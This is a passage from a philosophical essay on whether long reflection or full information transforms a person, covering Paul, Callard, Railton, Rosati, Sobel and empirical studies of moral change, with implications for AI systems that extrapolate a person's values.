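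Ismael thinks that people can learn much of what an experience is like by imagining it. Randell, in *Familiar transformative experiences*, points out that if views like hers are right and people can imagine these experiences beforehand, it is unclear how the experiences could be epistemically transformative. An idealized self with a superb imagination might therefore learn what parenthood is like without changing, or the imagining might change her as parenthood would. A woman who daydreams about motherhood for an evening changes little, but one who imagined every night of a child's first five years, in accurate detail, might end up with a parent's preferences. Nobody knows at what point between these two cases the change would begin.

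Experiences too small to transform someone individually can also do so together. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd describe a White person living in a non-White neighborhood. Over the years she sees officials dismiss her neighbors, finds public services patchy and watches the police treat local youths roughly. No single incident changes her, but eventually she may see them all as evidence of racism. Carel and Kidd propose a minimal reading of Paul's definition, on which any new knowledge counts toward the epistemic half and any slight revision of goals counts toward the personal half. Transformation then depends on the accumulated effect. Long reflection fits this description well, since it consists of thousands of small episodes, most of them forgettable.

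The minimal reading makes reflection transformative too easily. It implies that nearly everyone who reaches middle age has had a transformative experience, a result Carel and Kidd welcome because they want the concept to describe how people grow up. But then an idealized self may be no more of a stranger than the person the principal will be at sixty, and most people plan for that person without worrying that she is someone else. The neighborhood example supports the more modest claim that small steps can add up to a large change that nobody decided on. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the same pattern in love. Neither coffee nor dinner with a new acquaintance transforms anyone, yet after decades together each partner may have become someone they could not have imagined being when they met. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, how far real transformations are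 sudden or gradual still needs empirical research.

A thinker also cannot know where her deliberation will end without carrying it out. If she already knew which argument would persuade her, and accepted it, she would have nothing left to deliberate about. Ismael claims that even simple reflection, with no outward event, changes people's values and preferences, with effects they generally cannot know in advance. She attributes this to feedback among the parts of a person's psychology, which may allow a small new thought to have large effects. This is plausible, though Ismael offers no measurements to support it.

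A process can have an unforeseeable result without being transformative. Most people do not know what 347 times 86 is until they work it out, and learning that it is 29,842 does not change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nomy Arpaly thinks that much of our ignorance about unfamiliar experiences is of this kind. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the giraffe's stomach, but they could work this out with a minute's thought, without experiencing life as a giraffe.

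Multiplication is not transformative, because the person doing it accepts the same rules throughout and knows at the start what would count as a correct answer. When someone deliberates about values, the rules may change along with the answer. A woman who begins by giving no weight to tradition may, after ten years of reading, come to see it as the accumulated judgment of people wiser than she is. She could not have said at the start what would count as a correct answer, because by the standards she held then, her eventual answer rests on a bad argument.

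Carel and Kidd count the losses from transformative experience as well as the gains. Late in life, Thomas Aquinas and Blaise Pascal both had profound religious experiences that turned them against their own intellectual work. Aquinas judged his theology to be "straw", and Pascal wrote of the vanity of lives devoted to theoretical curiosity. Both men seem to have regarded the change as a great improvement. A long reflection could likewise lead a thinker to conclude that reflection is a poor way to find out what matters. An agent that followed her verdict would be relying on a method she rejects, while an agent that ignored it would be abandoning the method when it produced an unwelcome result.

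### Reasons, and steps that make sense one at a time

Defenders of reflection can grant that it changes people but argue that how it changes them is what matters. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, quotes Robert Noggle's account of a self that evolves by its own internal logic. The self's present attitudes determine how it responds to new information and inner conflicts, and Noggle regards the result as an authentic continuation of the earlier self. He contrasts this with sudden brain injury and "nefarious brain surgery", which can change a person's core attitudes without engaging them. If such a change is radical enough, he thinks, it may be proper to say that one self has been destroyed and another has taken its place.

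Reflection seems safe by Noggle's standard, however long it lasts. Michael Smith, whom Callard also quotes, is more confident still, holding that systematic reasoning creates new desires and destroys old ones, and that the person will see the new set as more rational as well as different. Paul's vampires were also pleased with their new preferences, but Smith's reasoner can explain hers by saying which inconsistency she removed and how.

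Suppose, then, that at every stage of a long reflection the person finds the next step intelligible and approves of it. It follows that she would have approved of the end at the beginning only if this kind of approval is transitive, as implication is. If it is like resemblance, which is not transitive, she could approve of every step and still have rejected the end at the beginning.

Implications carry all the way. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so a proof can take a mathematician from axioms she accepts to a theorem that astonishes her, and she has to accept the theorem as well. Resemblances do not carry. In a long row of paint samples that runs from yellow to red, each sample can look the same as its neighbor. To put it in numbers, imagine a person's values as a point on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that at each stage she approves of any change of up to d points.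 If v₀ is her starting point and vₙ is where she stands after n steps, all that follows is

|vₙ − v₀| ≤ n × d

With d = 2, fifty steps that she approved of one by one could take her from 0 to 100.

Real reflection mixes the two. Betty's decision to drop her cause is close to an inference, if she already minds her motive. Getting used to an idea that once seemed repellent is closer to moving along the paint samples. A long idealization would contain many steps of both kinds, and the actual self has no good reason to trust the chain unless she knows which kind produced most of the change.

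Reasons can also leave the next step open. Callard discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between joining the resistance and staying with his mother, and supposes that he cares deeply for both. Either choice would be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Ruth Chang's view that when existing reasons do not settle a choice, a person can strengthen one of them by an act of will. On her view, making such a choice transforms the person, because she becomes someone for whom it was the rational one. If Chang is right, the young man could reflect carefully, respond to reasons at every point, and become either a soldier or a devoted son.

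Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that since nobody can make a transformative choice rationally, people should at least make it reasonably, by softening the break with their old lives and keeping a way back, as when a couple lives together before marrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also discusses whether each small step toward a transformation might be rational even if a single leap would not be. For an idealization procedure, her advice suggests stopping at intervals to ask for the person's approval. But asking her at the latest stage doesn't protect against drift, since she approves of each step as it comes. The original person would have to be asked, and she may no longer understand the question. Reflection also doesn't always leave a way back. Adults can remember that they once believed in Santa Claus and still be unable to recover what it was like to believe it.

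### Working toward a value one only partly grasps

Callard adapts Galen Strawson's work on moral responsibility into a dilemma about new values, which suggests that reflection can never both transform a person and be her own doing. If a new value follows from the values she already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to, and has not really changed. If it does not follow from them, it came to her by accident or through outside influence, so she has changed but did not change herself. Defenders of idealization might be content with the first half, since it implies that reasoned reflection never takes a person away from herself. But the second half implies that whenever reflection does produce something new, it does not do so through reasons.

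Callard thinks people do acquire new values by their own efforts, but not by checking their values against each other. A woman may realize that, given her feminist convictions, she ought to care about a form of political activism, and still not care about it. This conflicts with Smith's claim that reasoning itself creates desires. If Callard is right, a century spent making one's values consistent could yield excellent judgments about them but transform the person very little.

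According to Callard, new values come from *aspiration*, in which a person works toward a value that she only partly grasps. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. The student does not love it yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to gain from the class. But unlike a student who wanted only a good grade, she would refuse a shortcut that brought the grade without any appreciation of music. Callard calls the music student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a value she will understand fully only later. The reason is based partly on what appeals to her now and partly on the outlook of the person she is trying to become.

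Callard states Strawson's dilemma as two requirements on the earlier self, S1, and the later self that she creates, S2:

- Continuity: the standards that apply to one of the two selves must depend on the standards that apply to the other.
- Novelty: S2 must have at least one value that does not depend on the values of S1.

They contradict each other only if the standards have to come from S1. Callard argues that they come from S2, because the student's early efforts at listening succeed or fail according to how close they bring her to the way a lover of music hears. She denies that this requires the future to cause the past, since the student's present wishes and ideas can bring about her later self in the ordinary way. She borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can never step off and start afresh, but they can turn a rowboat into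 a trireme as long as the people on board do the building.

On Callard's account, a person who takes part in her own transformation can remain its author, so reflection that alters her core preferences does not necessarily replace her. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers can help to transform someone, but typically only if that person participates. An idealization procedure that a machine works out in advance involves no effort by the actual person. It describes a hypothetical person who made the effort, and Callard's account does not settle how much of the hypothetical person's credit passes to the actual one.

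Her account also makes the calculation harder. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons*, many philosophers hold that rational extrapolation from a person's current desires can show what she has reason to do. But learning to value something new does not consist in satisfying the values one already has, so this extrapolation can't reach proleptic reasons. A machine that reasoned only from the music student's present desires might leave out the love of music she would have worked to acquire. If the machine included such efforts, it would have to choose which ones, since the same student might have taken up prayer or chess and become a different person in an equally respectable way.

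Critics doubt that aspiration needs a theory of its own. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, recalls that he used to detest running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, he found things in it to enjoy, and he eventually loved it for its own sake. At each point he had enough ordinary reasons to run, and he gained more as he went on. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. These objections do not weaken the case for reflection. If Katsafanas is right, a person can come to care about something new without any special kind of reason, which makes such changes easier to defend as rational.

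One of his remarks raises a more serious problem. He points out that all of Callard's aspirants have people to learn from. The music student can watch those who love music, and the medical student can watch doctors. As far as he can tell, Callard never discusses someone who aspires to value a thing that nobody else values. In the first decades of a long reflection, the thinker would have teachers, books and predecessors to learn from. After several centuries with enhanced faculties, she would have gone beyond everyone she might have looked up to, and Callard's account of aspiration would do little to explain why her further changes were rational.

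### A convert who argued and a convert who had a vision

In an invented example, Hannah, a historian and lifelong atheist, begins studying the evidence for the resurrection to refute a colleague. After fifteen years of reading and argument, she believes in God. Pascal, by contrast, converted in a single night, his "night of fire", which he recorded in the *Pensées*.

Pascal's and Hannah's core preferences may have changed equally. Both pray, and both think their old ambitions vain, so Hannah was personally transformed even though she reached faith by argument. The epistemic half of Paul's definition seems to separate them, because Pascal learned something that night that nobody could have told him, while Hannah relied on arguments that anyone can read in a library. But a real Hannah would almost certainly have done more than read. She would have gone to services to find out what believers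 meant, and perhaps tried to pray before she believed. Callard thinks people acquire values by acting and feeling as well as by thinking, and that someone who wants to value music behaves in some ways like a person who already loves it. By the end, Hannah too would have learned things through practice that are not in her notes.

Hannah can show the atheist she used to be much of the reasoning that changed her mind. Her earlier self could go through her notes, accepting one step and disputing the next, whereas Pascal could only report what had happened to him. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust the outcome, but it does not make Pascal's change irrational. If Saul really did meet Christ on the road to Damascus, he had better evidence than anything in Hannah's notes.

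Hannah's route may also be less reasoned than it looks. Perhaps she read the best defenders of Christianity in a lonely winter when her only kind neighbors were churchgoers, and read the best critics years later, when she had friends in the parish to lose. She can cite an argument, perhaps a good one, for every step. To test whether those arguments produced her faith, we can ask what would have happened if she had read the same books in a different order or in different company. If she would still have become a believer, the arguments probably did produce it. If she would often have remained an atheist, something else determined the outcome, much as an accident of health or weather might have brought on a vision. Yudkowsky's idea of spread, the range of results that extrapolation might reach, applies here to a single person's faith.

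The cases of the two converts suggest that slow change through argument can transform someone as much as sudden change can. The advantage of slow change is that other people, and to some extent the earlier self, can inspect it.

### When a predictor can report the outcome

Suppose an AI system has a detailed model of Hannah at thirty and forecasts that fifteen years of study would make her a believer. Hannah could not have known this without doing the studying. The system can do the studying for her, perhaps by simulating the fifteen years. Its forecast also avoids the difficulty Moss raises about statistics, because a model of Hannah herself does not depend on assigning her to a group.

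Hannah can now foresee that she will pray every day and find her present opinions shallow, but she may still be unable to imagine this change from the inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul distinguishes two ways of empathizing with one's future self. In the first, a person projects herself as she now is into the future situation. When Hannah does this, she imagines an atheist sitting bored in a pew. If the forecast is right, that picture is wrong, because the later Hannah will not be bored. In the second, a person takes up the point of view that her later self will have. Paul thinks people cannot do this when the later self is too unlike them.

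Reflection has one advantage over combat or childbirth, because its arguments can be shared with someone who hasn't gone through it. The system could give Hannah the reasons that would have persuaded her as well as the result. If she reads twenty pages and finds them convincing, she has reached the result in an afternoon, and the long reflection would not have been very transformative. If she is unconvinced, either the summary left out something important or the fifteen years would have changed her partly by means other than argument. In the second case, the forecast can be accurate and still give her no reason she can recognize. An agent could therefore learn a good deal about how transformative a proposed reflection is by trying to explain its result to the actual self. Yudkowsky's notion of distance, the difficulty of explaining the result to the present person, measures something similar.

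Expert advice usually works because the person seeking it already knows what she wants. In Callard's example, a patient can leave the knowledge of how to cure her to a doctor because she is certain that she wants to be well. An aspirant is not yet certain that she wants the value she is working toward. Because grasping that value is what she is trying to do, a mentor can help her but cannot do it for her. The system that forecasts Hannah's faith has the same limit, since it can keep her from being surprised but cannot appreciate anything for her.

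Telling Hannah the forecast could also make it wrong, because the system predicted what she would come to believe if she heard no prediction. Once she hears it, she may avoid theology out of defiance, or hurry toward a conclusion she now thinks inevitable. The system would need a forecast that remains true after she hears it, and none exists if she is determined to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. If the system doesn't tell her, its forecast stays accurate, but she has no chance to object. If it then acts on the forecast, it relies on approval she has never given.

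People may not want to use such forecasts even when they trust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a study by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) in which participants read short stories where careful deliberation and intuition favored different choices. In one story, the choice was between a romantic partner who felt right and one who was a better match according to a method that participants were to assume was accurate. Participants strongly favored the partner who felt right, and saw the choice as involving authenticity. These responses do not show what people would do with a forecast about their own lives, let alone what they ought to do, but they suggest that accuracy alone would not persuade many people to let a forecast decide who they become.

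### What experiments have measured

Psychologists have evidence that people are poor judges of how much they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described the "end-of-history illusion". They asked adults of different ages how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they expected in the future. One objection is that the comparison relies on memory, so people who exaggerate how different they used to be would produce the same gap without underestimating future change. In any case, the study covered ordinary years of work, family and aging, and it does not show how much of the change came from thinking.

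Deliberative polls, a format the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closer to measuring the effect of thinking. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens about a public issue, give them balanced briefing papers, and let them discuss the issue in moderated groups and question experts. The researchers then survey the same people again. Opinions often shift. But participants usually have only a few days together, and the shift may fade once they return to the people they usually talk to. A person's view of energy policy can also change a lot while the things she cares about most stay the same.

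Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tracked individuals' moral judgments over up to five sessions, held at most three days apart. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking, and any violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognize them. The researchers analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

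For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a person gave her more frequent answer. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten had a stability of 0.8 for that pair, meaning she departed from her usual answer 20 percent of the time. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less steady when the features were more evenly divided. People who considered more features were less consistent, and so, to a smaller degree, were people who took longer to answer. Longer thought may have unsettled their judgments, or they may have taken longer because they were already unsure.

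These percentages don't distinguish a change of mind from wavering. Someone who chose Patient A the first four times and Patient B the remaining six would have a stability of 0.6, as would someone who made the same choices in no particular order, but only the first seems to have changed their mind. And because each pair appeared twice in every session, some of the changes happened within a single sitting, which leaves little room for reflection.

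To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models. The models became less similar as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). About a third of the participants (147) were in the steadier half for both their answers and their models. These people tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or may have been working out what really mattered to them. An AI system meant to follow their values should ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but a record of their choices does not show which it was. The researchers conclude that future studies need to collect people's reasons as well.

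Another 153 participants were in the less steady half on both measures, and the weight they gave to each feature shifted considerably from session to session. The researchers also trained AI models to predict individual answers, a modest version of the outside predictor. With a separate model for each person, the average error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the steadiest group. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unsteady group grew as participants answered more questions, clearly so in three of the four comparisons. Each model learned from a few hundred answers at most, so better predictors might be much more accurate. They would still need to distinguish an unsteady person who is changing her values from one who has not yet formed any.

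The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and doctors allocating real kidneys might change their judgments less. The experiment lasted at most two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. None of this research tests reflection on the scale that idealization assumes. The kidney study did not require anyone to read, argue or try out a different way of life between sessions, and even the ten years in the end-of-history study are short compared with the education that Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer would need.

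## Whether one fully informed adviser can compare the lives a person might lead

If a fully informed version of the principal exists, she has to compare the lives the actual person might lead and judge which would be best for that person. This section leaves aside how much the learning has changed her. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the hope that she could make this judgment from a "birds-eye point of view", a single standpoint that includes every point of view she would have in leading each of those lives. Rosati and several other philosophers doubt that anyone could occupy it.

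### Why Railton's adviser does not say what he wants for himself

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the revisions that led from simpler theories of informed desire to Railton's. Someone who knows the facts about one option also needs to know the alternatives and be able to take the facts in. To choose between two films, he also needs to know how each would affect him, and it seems he can learn this only by watching them. The revised theory is about what he would desire if he had understood and experienced every life open to him and reasoned well about the means to his ends.

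The informed person now has different tastes from the actual one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self longs to work on a hard problem, but doing so has little to do with a good life for the laborer. The film-goer in the first section had the opposite problem. He needed to look up the times, but full information removed his wish to do so.

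Railton avoids both counterexamples by asking what A+, the informed self, would want A, the actual self, to want. A+ can want theorems for himself and something else for the laborer. A+ knows when the film starts and that A does not, so he wants A to look it up. A+ may have learned to appreciate fine wines and still see that A would not enjoy an expensive bottle enough to justify the price.

Railton leaves open how A+ decides what to want for A. Shemmer compares A+ to John, who wants his neighbor to clean their common path more often. John's desire shows what John cares about, but not what is good for the neighbor. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect him of wanting A to suffer rather than conclude that hard work was good for A. Defenders of the theory presumably expect A+ to feel goodwill toward A, but goodwill means wanting someone to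 fare well, and faring well is what the theory was supposed to define. The wine example has the same flaw, since A+ has to know what A would enjoy and how much that matters to A's life.

Shemmer tries to do without goodwill. He requires A+ to give only reasonable advice that A could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone A has good reason to trust could see its justification. He tests this on a case in which the informed self has converted to a religion, which the evidence permits but does not require. The informed self now thinks it desirable that A convert too, but it would be unreasonable for A to do so, even if A knew what the informed self wanted. Shemmer concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for A is limited by the information he could reliably convey to A. He also thinks that this no longer matches our ordinary idea of a person's good, so we must give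 up either the theory or our intuitions.

The restriction makes A+ much safer to follow. But it also stops him from recommending any life whose appeal A could learn only by experience, and A most needs advice about those lives.

### Advice that fails to engage the person

Full-information theories are appealing largely because consulting an improved version of the person herself looks like a good way to meet the *resonance constraint*. This constraint requires that what is good for a person not be alien to her and be able to engage what she cares about. Railton accepts it because he wants an account of a person's good that is not "intolerably alienating". Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* also holds that the ends by which we judge the success of someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Rosati's first argument is that full information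 violates the constraint.

Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, illustrates the argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathize with the friends to grasp how much discomfort this causes. But if the woman lacks empathy, the wishes of an empathetic adviser may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

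Railton could dismiss the pie example, because an adviser who loves chocolate but knows that her actual self hates it would not want her actual self to order it. The tactless woman is harder for him, because her adviser has acquired a concern for other people that will shape what the adviser wants for her. If the woman wants to keep her friends, the adviser can warn her that they are starting to avoid her, much as Lonnie-Plus warns Lonnie about the milk, but if she doesn't mind losing them, the adviser has nothing to appeal to.

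According to Shemmer, Rosati requires only that a person feel some pull on learning that she would want the recommended thing under full information. The thing itself need not move her. Norlin points out that Rosati states her constraint in terms of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A grieving person's indifference to food would therefore not show that food is bad for her. So Rosati also idealizes the person, but only mildly, and the self she consults is still recognizably the one who has to live the life.

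Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati offers for the constraint that nothing can enhance a person's well-being in itself unless she is capable of caring about it, and finds that none succeeds. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, does not find it absurd that an addict who is forced to give up his addiction is better off, for reasons of dignity or autonomy, even if he will never be in a position to appreciate it. Someone who agrees can ignore Rosati's first argument, but then it is hard to explain why the adviser should be a version of the addict, since a wise stranger might know as much about dignity.

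Sobel accepts the constraint but denies that informed desires violate it. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, then it suits him, even though he does not want it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" gives him a reason that is not alien to him. The example works because he could eat the ice cream and still be much the same person. The tactless woman, by contrast, would have to acquire a new sensibility before her adviser's recommendation appealed to her.

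Shemmer reports Rosati's own doubts about how far the argument goes. The actual woman may protest that the informed person is "not really her", but Rosati does not think the two have to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The adviser can still have authority if her standpoint addresses the concerns that led the woman to seek advice. Rosati also worries that acquiring full information changes a personality so much that it might introduce traits no one should defer to.

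Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati. Rosati objects that the account identifies a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them, and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals belong among her motives. If the tactless woman is ashamed of her coldness and wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser speaks to something she already cares about. Yudkowsky's Fred, who hates Steve and hopes to stop hating, has an ideal of this sort.

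Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information brings about are beneficial. This reply needs a standard of benefit. If the adviser's verdict determines what benefits a person, nobody can use that verdict to show that the changes that produced the adviser were beneficial. The woman's own ideals could provide the standard instead, but then the reply would not cover someone who has never wished to be kinder.

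### A judge who can appreciate everything

So far Rosati has granted that there could be a fully informed adviser. Her second, more radical argument is that the idea does not make sense, because some choices require the adviser to compare very different lives from a standpoint independent of both.

A person can compare licorice and peach ice cream by eating both. As Norlin notes, eating licorice does not give her different tastes from the ones she would have had if she had chosen peach. In Rosati's contrasting case, a person chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, and so decides whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change to suit each life, and Rosati doubts that such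 an adviser would have enough personality left to prefer one.

The choice between a religious and a secular life has the same structure. Hannah, the historian in the previous section, could become a believer or remain an atheist. To appreciate the devout life, her adviser would have to pray as someone who thinks God is listening. To appreciate the secular life, the adviser would have to feel what it is like to make her own purposes in a universe without God, perhaps with a sense of freedom that the believer regards as an illusion. If she judges as a believer, she will probably find the secular life impoverished, and if she judges as an atheist, she may find the life of prayer sad or even absurd. If she has neither outlook, she has lost much of what would make one life matter more to her than the other.

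Sobel reached a similar view. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A person's attachments, blind spots and habits of attention limit what she can appreciate, but they also shape her preferences.

Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories on which full information means knowing everything about one's options. A theory could instead require the adviser to know only as much as the person is capable of knowing, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept it. Such an adviser could certainly exist, since she would be the actual person on a very good day, with the facts in front of her. But the tactless woman may be incapable of knowing how her friends feel, and then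 her adviser would not know either. If "capable" includes what she could learn after years of training, the training may cause the personality changes that Norlin's proposal was meant to avoid.

Campbell defends comparison by asking the adviser an easier question. Instead of saying which life she wants for the actual person, she says which feels better to live through, taken as a whole. She enters each life, experiences it completely and, once outside again, compares the lives in pairs. A life gets two points for winning a comparison, one point if she cannot tell the two apart, and none for losing. The points produce a ranking even where, as with the paint samples, X is too close to Y to call, and Y too close to Z, while X is clearly better than Z:

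| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Campbell expects all idealized judges who used this method to reach about the same ranking, since how good a life feels is a fact about the life that the judge only has to notice. He concedes that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same time. But people easily compare chocolate and strawberry, though nobody can fully taste both at once either.

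This is a good reply to the claim that comparison requires occupying both points of view at once. But, as Campbell recognizes, it is not enough to defend Railton's adviser. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and most people, if idealized, would presumably not want that life for their actual selves. To decide which life to want, a judge has to draw on her own concerns, and judges with different concerns can disagree.

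Campbell also considers an adviser who is obtuse whenever he steps out of the lives he has been sampling. He suggests that experiencing so many points of view would gradually make the adviser less obtuse. That is plausible, but the adviser would then no longer be much like the obtuse person he advises, so Rosati's first argument applies again.

### Living every life and remembering them together

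In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel calls the full-information approach unworkable. According to crazy88's post, Sobel's case relies partly on two claims. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, which is close to Paul's view of transformative experience. The second is that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way. Sobel later illustrated the second claim with first kisses. A person might have had her first kiss with any of several people, but after kissing one of them, she could no longer experience kissing another as a first kiss.

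An adviser who lived the possible lives one after another, remembering the earlier ones, would be misinformed about the later ones. Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If each life included 1963, the news would shock the adviser only the first time. In the remaining lives he would not feel what the person living them would feel.

Sobel considers a remedy, the *amnesia model*, in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next:

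1. The adviser lives one of the possible lives from the inside, with no memory of having lived any other.
2. He forgets that life and lives the next one.
3. When he has lived them all, he recovers every memory and compares them.

The first two steps give the adviser every first kiss and every piece of shocking news as the person in that life would have had it. The third step is the problem, because suddenly recalling a life from one outlook may be very unlike having lived it from another. Suppose that Hannah's adviser has lived one life as a nun and another as a contented atheist. When the memories return, she remembers being certain that God heard her, and she also remembers decades in which the idea seemed childish. She no longer feels about the convent as the nun did. Her outlook is now neither the nun's nor the atheist's, and it may not allow her to evaluate either life adequately.

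Sobel also suspects that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could require her to be sane, as we require her to reason well, but if anyone enough like the original person to serve as a standard for her good would go mad, no suitable adviser exists. This objection is weaker than the one about memory because it relies on a guess about how a human mind would react to thousands of recovered lifetimes. A theorist who has already given the adviser inhuman powers of memory can also give her the strength to bear what she remembers. But each added power makes her less like the person she advises, which counts against this reply.

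In Sobel's remaining objection to such an adviser, the adviser concludes that the actual person would be better off dead, because the ordinary person's life looks dreadful to someone who has known what it is like to understand everything. The post compares the adviser to someone judging his own life after an accident has severely damaged his mind. He might find that life unbearable because it is so much worse than his old one, although someone who had never known anything else could find it well worth living. To use invented numbers, suppose 0 means a life barely worth living, the ordinary person's life has a value of 30, and the adviser's has a value of 100. The adviser may react to the drop of 70 and overlook that 30 is greater than 0.

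Sobel objects that the adviser may recommend death because of a comparison that doesn't show how well the actual person is doing, though he does not deny that death is sometimes good for a person. Psychologists have found that people usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so designers of an idealization procedure could try to correct for this bias. But they would find this difficult without first deciding how good an ordinary life is, which the adviser was supposed to tell them.

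Despite raising these objections, Sobel still thinks in the later article that informed-desire theories are the most plausible account of well-being available, though he allows that serious criticisms remain unanswered. But his defense of idealizing depends on giving a person a "perfect forecast" of her options, and it fails where no such forecast is possible, as when her options are all her possible first kisses.

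### Advisers who disagree

So far the difficulty has been producing one competent adviser, but there may also be too many. Sobel observes that a person's outlook changes over time, so each stage of her life has its own idealized version, and these may give conflicting advice. Campbell gives the example of Susan, who is fifty. We could idealize her at five, at twenty or today. If we decide that she would judge best at the end of her life, after a full life's experience, there are still an enormous number of possible older Susans to consider, because she could grow old in many different ways.

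One response is to rely on the adviser from a single time, but it is hard to justify the choice of time. Another is to say that the advisers would all agree once they knew everything, which is a substantial claim that needs defending. The remaining response is to combine their views, which requires deciding how to weigh them against each other. Suppose that Hannah's informed self at thirty gives the secular life 10 and the devout life 6, and that her informed self at sixty gives them 3 and 5. If we add the scores, the secular life wins by 13 to 11. But a point may not mean the same to both. If one of the older Hannah's points equals three of the younger one's, the secular life loses by 19 to 21. In a post, Crazy88 calls this a version, inside one person, of the familiar difficulty of comparing how well off different people are.

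Conflicting advice can arise even at a single moment. According to Campbell, Velleman argues that because a person cannot know everything, her psychology would have to change significantly for her to do so. Many different changes could make this possible, and they could leave her wanting different things. There may then be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything. A theorist can choose one method of informing her, but Campbell warns that the choice may be arbitrary, or designed to produce a verdict the theorist already favored.

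Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy calls for repeated and vivid attention to the facts, but what a person chooses may depend on how the facts are presented. A man deciding whether to have a risky operation could study survival figures until he knows them by heart, or he could watch films of patients recovering in intensive care. Both are accurate, and he could find either vivid, but he might choose surgery after the first and refuse it after the second. Brandt does not specify which he should use.

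Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that the number of times someone has an experience or considers a fact can change his reaction to it, since he may become bored, bitter or indifferent. Order matters too. Campbell notes that an ice cream flavor may seem worse after mint chocolate chip than after something like lima bean. Similarly, a quiet life as a village teacher could seem worse to an adviser who had just finished a life of fame. Campbell thinks the amnesia model removes these distortions, because each life begins fresh however often the adviser goes through it. It does remove them while she is living each life, but she finally has to think about the lives together, and Velleman's question about how to present them to her arises again then.

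These objections have little force when a single fact settles the matter. In one of Loeb's own examples of progress through information, someone wishes to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. He will drop the wish whether he reads this in a newspaper or hears it from the judge. Most of the advice people need is probably like this, and one adviser can give it. A theorist could accept that the remaining cases have no determinate answer. On this view, if some informed versions of Hannah recommend the convent and others recommend her present life, neither life is better for her. This is consistent, but it leaves her without advice on the biggest decision of her life.

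### A parliament of possible selves

In 2013, crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser proposed replacing the single adviser with a parliament, using an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The procedure simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths of development. Some of these versions become members of the parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. In Hannah's case, the members would include believers and atheists of various ages. The believers might agree to let her keep her university career, which the atheists value, if the atheists agreed to leave her Sundays free for church.

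In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky explained why such a procedure appeals to someone building a machine. Telling a programmer that a chess program should make "good moves" is useless, because he needs a definition that a computer could apply, even if no real computer can apply it perfectly. Yudkowsky did not consider the parliament a plausible ultimate theory of value, but he liked it as a way to turn several possible volitions, even within one person, into a coherent result.

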